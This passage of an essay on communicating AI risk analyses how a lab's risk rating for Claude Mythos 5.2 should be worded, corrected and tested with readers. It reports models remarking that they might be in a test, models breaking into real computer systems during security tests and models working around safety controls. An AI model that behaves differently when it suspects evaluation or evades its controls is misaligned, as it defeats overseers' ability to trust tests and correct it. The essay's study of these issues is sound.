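The remaining steps are political. On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development, which gave Americans something specific to ask their representatives to support. Most people could write to a representative, which takes ten minutes and no special skill, so their doubts are likely to be about whether it would work. President Trump had dismissed the fear of extinction, other countries might carry on, and a single letter might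 make little difference. In Bigsby and Albarracín's data, fear appeals were more effective when they included information that the recommended step works, while reassurance that people can manage the step added nothing. A campaigner who stresses how easy it is to sign a petition may therefore be addressing the wrong doubt.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer some reason to think such steps work, citing a count of nearly 300 American interest groups credited with changing a policy since 1945. But a list of successes can't show how often campaigns succeed, because it leaves out the groups that failed.

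### Informing and mobilising

Health agencies also want people to act, and the CDC counts promoting action among its core principles. Nobody objected that the mpox advice was meant to change behaviour. The men who followed it were reducing their own risk and could see why it would work. Asking people to support a law is different, because they can accept everything a scientist says about a danger and still reasonably reject the law on grounds of cost, freedom or who would enforce it. Someone trying to mobilise the public has a reason to leave out these objections, which they would include if they only wanted to inform people.

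The difference also shows in how a communicator chooses examples. Trippenbach and colleagues note that after a widely reported death, people tend to think such deaths are more common than they are. They then recommend telling vivid stories of present harms, such as the suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots, regardless of how common those harms may be. This is sound advice for getting attention, but it relies on people overestimating how common the harms are, a mistake that an official would be obliged to correct. An honest communicator could still tell such a story and also say how many cases are known.

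Trippenbach and colleagues hope that concern about jobs and children will create what they call "policy demand" for measures against AI's wider risks, including the most severe. The worry about jobs is genuine and deserves an answer for its own sake. But a law that limits children's use of chatbots would not stop a lab from building a system that improves itself. People who supported limits on superintelligence because they feared for their jobs might also withdraw their support if employment did not fall. By contrast, the men who cut down on casual sex in 2022 knew they were doing so because of mpox, so they could decide for themselves when the reason had gone.

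## What would a sound public statement about an AI danger say?

Someone who only wants to inform the public about an AI danger can still mislead people with accurate facts. Anthropic had to choose its words when it released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from the model as low, but added a caveat. In tests, Mythos 5.2 remarked more often than other recent Claude models that it might be in a test, which makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

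The rating matters to ordinary users too, even though only vetted organisations can use Mythos 5.2 directly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.2, which anyone can use, as the same underlying model with stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology.

### What "low" covers

Anthropic publishes its ratings in system cards, the test reports it releases with its models. The *System Card* (2026) for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, states that the rating concerns "catastrophic harm from misalignment", meaning harm from a model that pursues something other than what people intend. The rating therefore doesn't cover fraud, lost jobs or people who use the model to make weapons.

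The scale also has a rating below "low". In June Anthropic rated this risk "very low" for Mythos 5. By 1 September, the rating had risen to "low" in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1. The company attributed the rise to greater uncertainty after it disclosed that its models had got into real computer systems during security tests. Someone who reads only the November rating will probably find "low" comforting and won't know that the rating was lower in June.

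The caveat weakens one of the main supports for the rating. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the August document behind the September ratings, argues that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, based partly on the company's own tests of its models. It lists several limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous flaw, and that a model without the flaw always passes the test. If a flawed model passes one time in ten, a pass cuts the chance of a flaw to about 0.5 per cent. If a flawed model often recognises the test and so passes six times in ten, a pass cuts the chance only to about 3 per cent.

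Nobody outside the company can do this calculation for Mythos 5.2. A LessWrong contributor, cheema (2026), complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the model's system card gives neither the direction nor the size of evaluation awareness's effect on its behaviour. A model that expects a test might behave better or worse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that during the break-ins, the models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. A model that mistakes a real system for an exercise may do damage it would otherwise avoid.

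### Two ways to get it wrong

Anthropic wrote none of the statements below. A reassuring version might read:

> Claude Mythos 5.2 is safe. We tested it extensively before release, and so did independent experts. The risk is low, and there is no cause for concern.

"Safe" is a stronger word than the rating supports, and the statement leaves out the caveat. The mention of experts is true but easy to misread. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, tested Mythos 5.2 before release, but to judge how well the model does AI research, not whether it misbehaves. The system card's section on alignment also covers tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, but the caveat applies to those too, because a model may also recognise an outsider's test.

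An alarming version could use the same facts:

> Anthropic's most powerful AI can detect when people are watching it and could be hiding how it really behaves. The company released it even though nobody can predict what it will do next.

Each sentence exaggerates something true. The statement presents a remark that a situation might be a test as knowledge, and changes "harder to predict" to impossible to predict. "Hiding" suggests a motive for which Anthropic reported no evidence. The statement also omits the low rating, and "anyway" implies that the company ignored the finding.

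### A fuller version, sentence by sentence

The left-hand column of this table, read from top to bottom, is a complete statement. X stands for a figure that Anthropic would have to supply, because its summaries give only the word "low". The date, the conditions for raising the rating, and the promise to compare the model's behaviour with and without signs of a test are invented to show what such commitments would look like.

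| Statement | Reason to include it | What supports the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Many people worry that AI could get out of control, and some of our own staff share that worry. | Sandman advises speakers to acknowledge a reasonable fear before they respond to it. | Practitioners' judgement alone |
| We rate the risk that Claude Mythos 5.2 will cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions as low. | Readers need to know which danger the rating covers, as they did with H5N1. | Practitioners' judgement alone |
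| By "low" we mean a chance of less than X per cent over the next year. | Many of Mishra and Dexter's readers badly overestimated "a small number of reports". | One study, which did not test adding the figure |
| We change our ratings as we learn more. | An explanation of why advice changes protected scientists' reputations when Gretton and colleagues reminded people of past changes. | An experiment with a longer explanation |
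| In June this rating was "very low", but we raised it after finding that some of our models had broken into other organisations' computers during security tests. | Without this, "low" conceals a change for the worse. | Practitioners' judgement alone. Reminders of change can cost some trust |
| We could be wrong, because in tests this model remarked more often than our other recent ones that it might be in a test, and it may behave differently elsewhere. | The message that did best for Southwell and colleagues gave a reason for its uncertainty. | One large experiment, which combined several elements |
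| Some doubt is normal with any new model, but we have more than usual about this one. | The same message told readers that uncertainty was normal, but similar wording did not help in a Spanish experiment on flu vaccine. | Experiments that disagree |
| We are checking records of its work inside our company for harmful behaviour, and testing whether it acts differently when it sees no sign of a test. | The CDC advises officials to explain how they are trying to find out what they don't know. | Mostly practitioners' judgement |
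| We will raise the rating if it does serious harm against instructions in ordinary use, or behaves much worse when it sees no sign of a test. | Outsiders can then check whether the company keeps to its own rule. | Practitioners' judgement alone |
| We will report on both by 29 January 2027, even if nothing has changed. | Southwell's best message promised an update and said when. | The same large experiment |

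The experimental support is weaker than it looks in the table. Southwell's team tested a message about food poisoning, and people may be less forgiving of a company that admits doubt about its own product. If the statement is too long, the sentence about doubt being normal should be cut first, because the experiments had conflicting results and the explanation for the doubt works without it.

The sentence about what would raise the rating would probably be the hardest to get past a company's lawyers, because it commits the company in advance. Critics want that kind of commitment. Without it, a company can choose a threshold after seeing its results and set it just above them. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a long blog review of the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk is still low, but complains that Anthropic has not made clear what test result would have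 crossed its threshold in the separate rating for biological weapons.

The CDC's principles call for a protective step, but the statement doesn't include one because no household could protect itself from a catastrophe of this kind. It also doesn't mention expert disagreement. If qualified people disputed the rating, the company would need to add how their view differs and why.

### Testing it before release

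An AI lab chooses its own release date, so it has time to test how people understand a statement, while an agency facing an outbreak may have only hours to write one.

Researchers would randomly assign each participant to read the reassuring, alarming or fuller version. To measure understanding, they would ask what kind of harm the rating covers, whether the risk has gone up or down since June, and whether anyone has caught the model deceiving its testers. Readers of the shorter versions would have to guess some answers, which would show what impression the statement left. Participants would then rate how worried they are and how much they trust the statement and the company, and say what they intend to do. Because intentions predict behaviour poorly, the researchers should also invite participants to sign up for the January update and count how many do.

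The number of participants depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. For two groups of equal size, the usual formula is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here n is the number of people in each group, and d is the same measure of difference as in the trust experiments. The 1.96 sets a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when there is no real difference, and the 0.84 sets an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one (80 per cent power). Detecting a difference of 0.2 takes about 390 people per version, or 1,170 for all three. Detecting half that difference takes four times as many, about 1,570 per version and 4,710 in all.

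The larger test is better because stating uncertainty usually changes trust in a speaker by less than 0.2 standard deviations. With 390 people per version, researchers would miss a true difference of 0.1 standard deviations about 70% of the time, and might wrongly conclude that the wording had no effect.

Next, the researchers would ask half the readers of each version to imagine that Anthropic had found the model working around its safety controls in ordinary use and had raised the rating. The other half would read something unrelated, as a control, because answers can change when people are asked the same question twice. Everyone would then rate their trust again. With 1,570 people per version, about 785 would get the bad news, enough to detect a difference of about 0.14 between versions. In Batteux's experiment on vaccine announcements, the difference after the bad news was 0.34. Detecting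 a difference of 0.1 would take 3,140 people per version.

The researchers should also decide in advance what would count as success. Comparing each pair of the three versions on understanding, worry, trust and intention makes twelve comparisons. If there were no real differences and the comparisons were independent, at least one would still look significant 46 per cent of the time. The reassuring version may well win the most trust on the first day, so better criteria are how much readers understood and how much trust remained after the bad news. Worry has no correct level, but the researchers could check that readers worry more when the same statement gives the rating as "high". If they don't, the wording is failing to convey the rating.

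Most of the public would never see the full statement, so some participants should read only a one-sentence summary written by a journalist who has seen it. If the summaries keep the risk rating but leave out the uncertainty, as happened when television covered WHO's hantavirus assessment, the company should put both in one sentence, such as "We rate the risk as low, but we are less sure of that than we were in June."

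### When the statement proves wrong

People need to know whether a risk rating changed because the evidence changed or because an earlier report misstated the rating. WHO's situation reports of 23, 24 and 25 January 2020 gave the global risk from the new coronavirus as "moderate". The report of 26 January gave it as "high", and a footnote explained that the three earlier reports had summarised the risk incorrectly. WHO's assessment had not changed since 22 January.

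The footnote identified the faulty reports and showed that the danger had not suddenly grown. It didn't explain how the error had happened, and anyone who had read "moderate" in a newspaper was unlikely to see the footnote. A correction should be as prominent as the mistake, and the agency should send it directly to journalists who repeated the error.

Anthropic (2026) made a similar mistake in the other direction. The summary of its June system card for Mythos 5 called the alignment risk "low", while the detailed section called it "very low". The company corrected the summary on 25 June, 16 days after publication, and recorded the change in a dated list at the front of the card. Overstating a danger can also mislead readers. Anyone who had seen "low" in the uncorrected June summary and "low" again in September would have concluded that the rating had not changed over the summer, when Anthropic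 had raised it because of the break-ins.

A statement needs a longer explanation when it reports new evidence. On 9 September Anthropic explained why it had reported three break-ins in July and now had to report a fourth. Its first search had covered about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did, but had missed a set in which the model also had internet access. Staff came across that set in August while gathering records to share with METR. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

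This is a good correction because readers can see what the company missed, why, and what it did next. The wider search found the known incidents again, which is some evidence that it works, though it might still miss a different kind of incident. The company also relied on Claude to review the conduct of Claude models.

If Mythos 5.2 turned out to be more dangerous than its rating, a correction along the same lines might read:

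> On 9 November we rated this risk as low. We now rate it as moderate because we have since found the model working around its safety controls in ordinary use. We have limited what the model can do while we investigate, and we will report again on 29 January as planned.

The evidence for this form is practitioners' judgement and the cases above. The vaccine experiments measured how much trust remained after bad news and did not compare ways of delivering it. A lab could add that comparison to its test by giving readers the bad news in two versions, one with an explanation and one without.

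### Judging other people's statements

Few people will ever write such a statement, but many will have to decide how seriously to take one. These signs apply to warnings and reassurances alike, and they show how far a reader can check a statement, not whether it is true:

- The speaker names the harm, who might suffer it and over what period. "AI is dangerous" and "our AI is safe" are both too vague to be wrong.
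- A rating comes with its scale and its previous value.
- A small percentage comes with a total. In Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1, monitoring inside the company caught misbehaviour such as working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the outputs it checked. That could still be up to 100 cases in every million.
- The evidence would probably have looked different if the speaker were wrong.
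- Outside experts examined the danger in question, and they disclose who controlled their report. Anthropic could edit METR's summary of its Mythos 5.2 tests before METR approved the final text. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the August report itself, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. They state that it redacted nothing and that their conclusions did not change. That openness counts in their favour, but a review on those terms deserves less weight than one with full access.
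- The speaker gives a specific reason for doubt and says what would change the assessment.
- The speaker has something to lose by making the statement.
- The speaker sets a date for the next update and kept the last one.

Coxon's warning in September meets some of these criteria. He named the harm and the time period, and probably gave up a fortune to speak. But he gave no probability and didn't say when to revisit the question. Anthropic's reply about its safeguards does worse, since it named no harm, offered no evidence that readers could check, and required no sacrifice from the company. This comparison doesn't settle who was right about the danger. A frightened person may leave some of these items out of a true warning, so it is worth asking the speaker for them.
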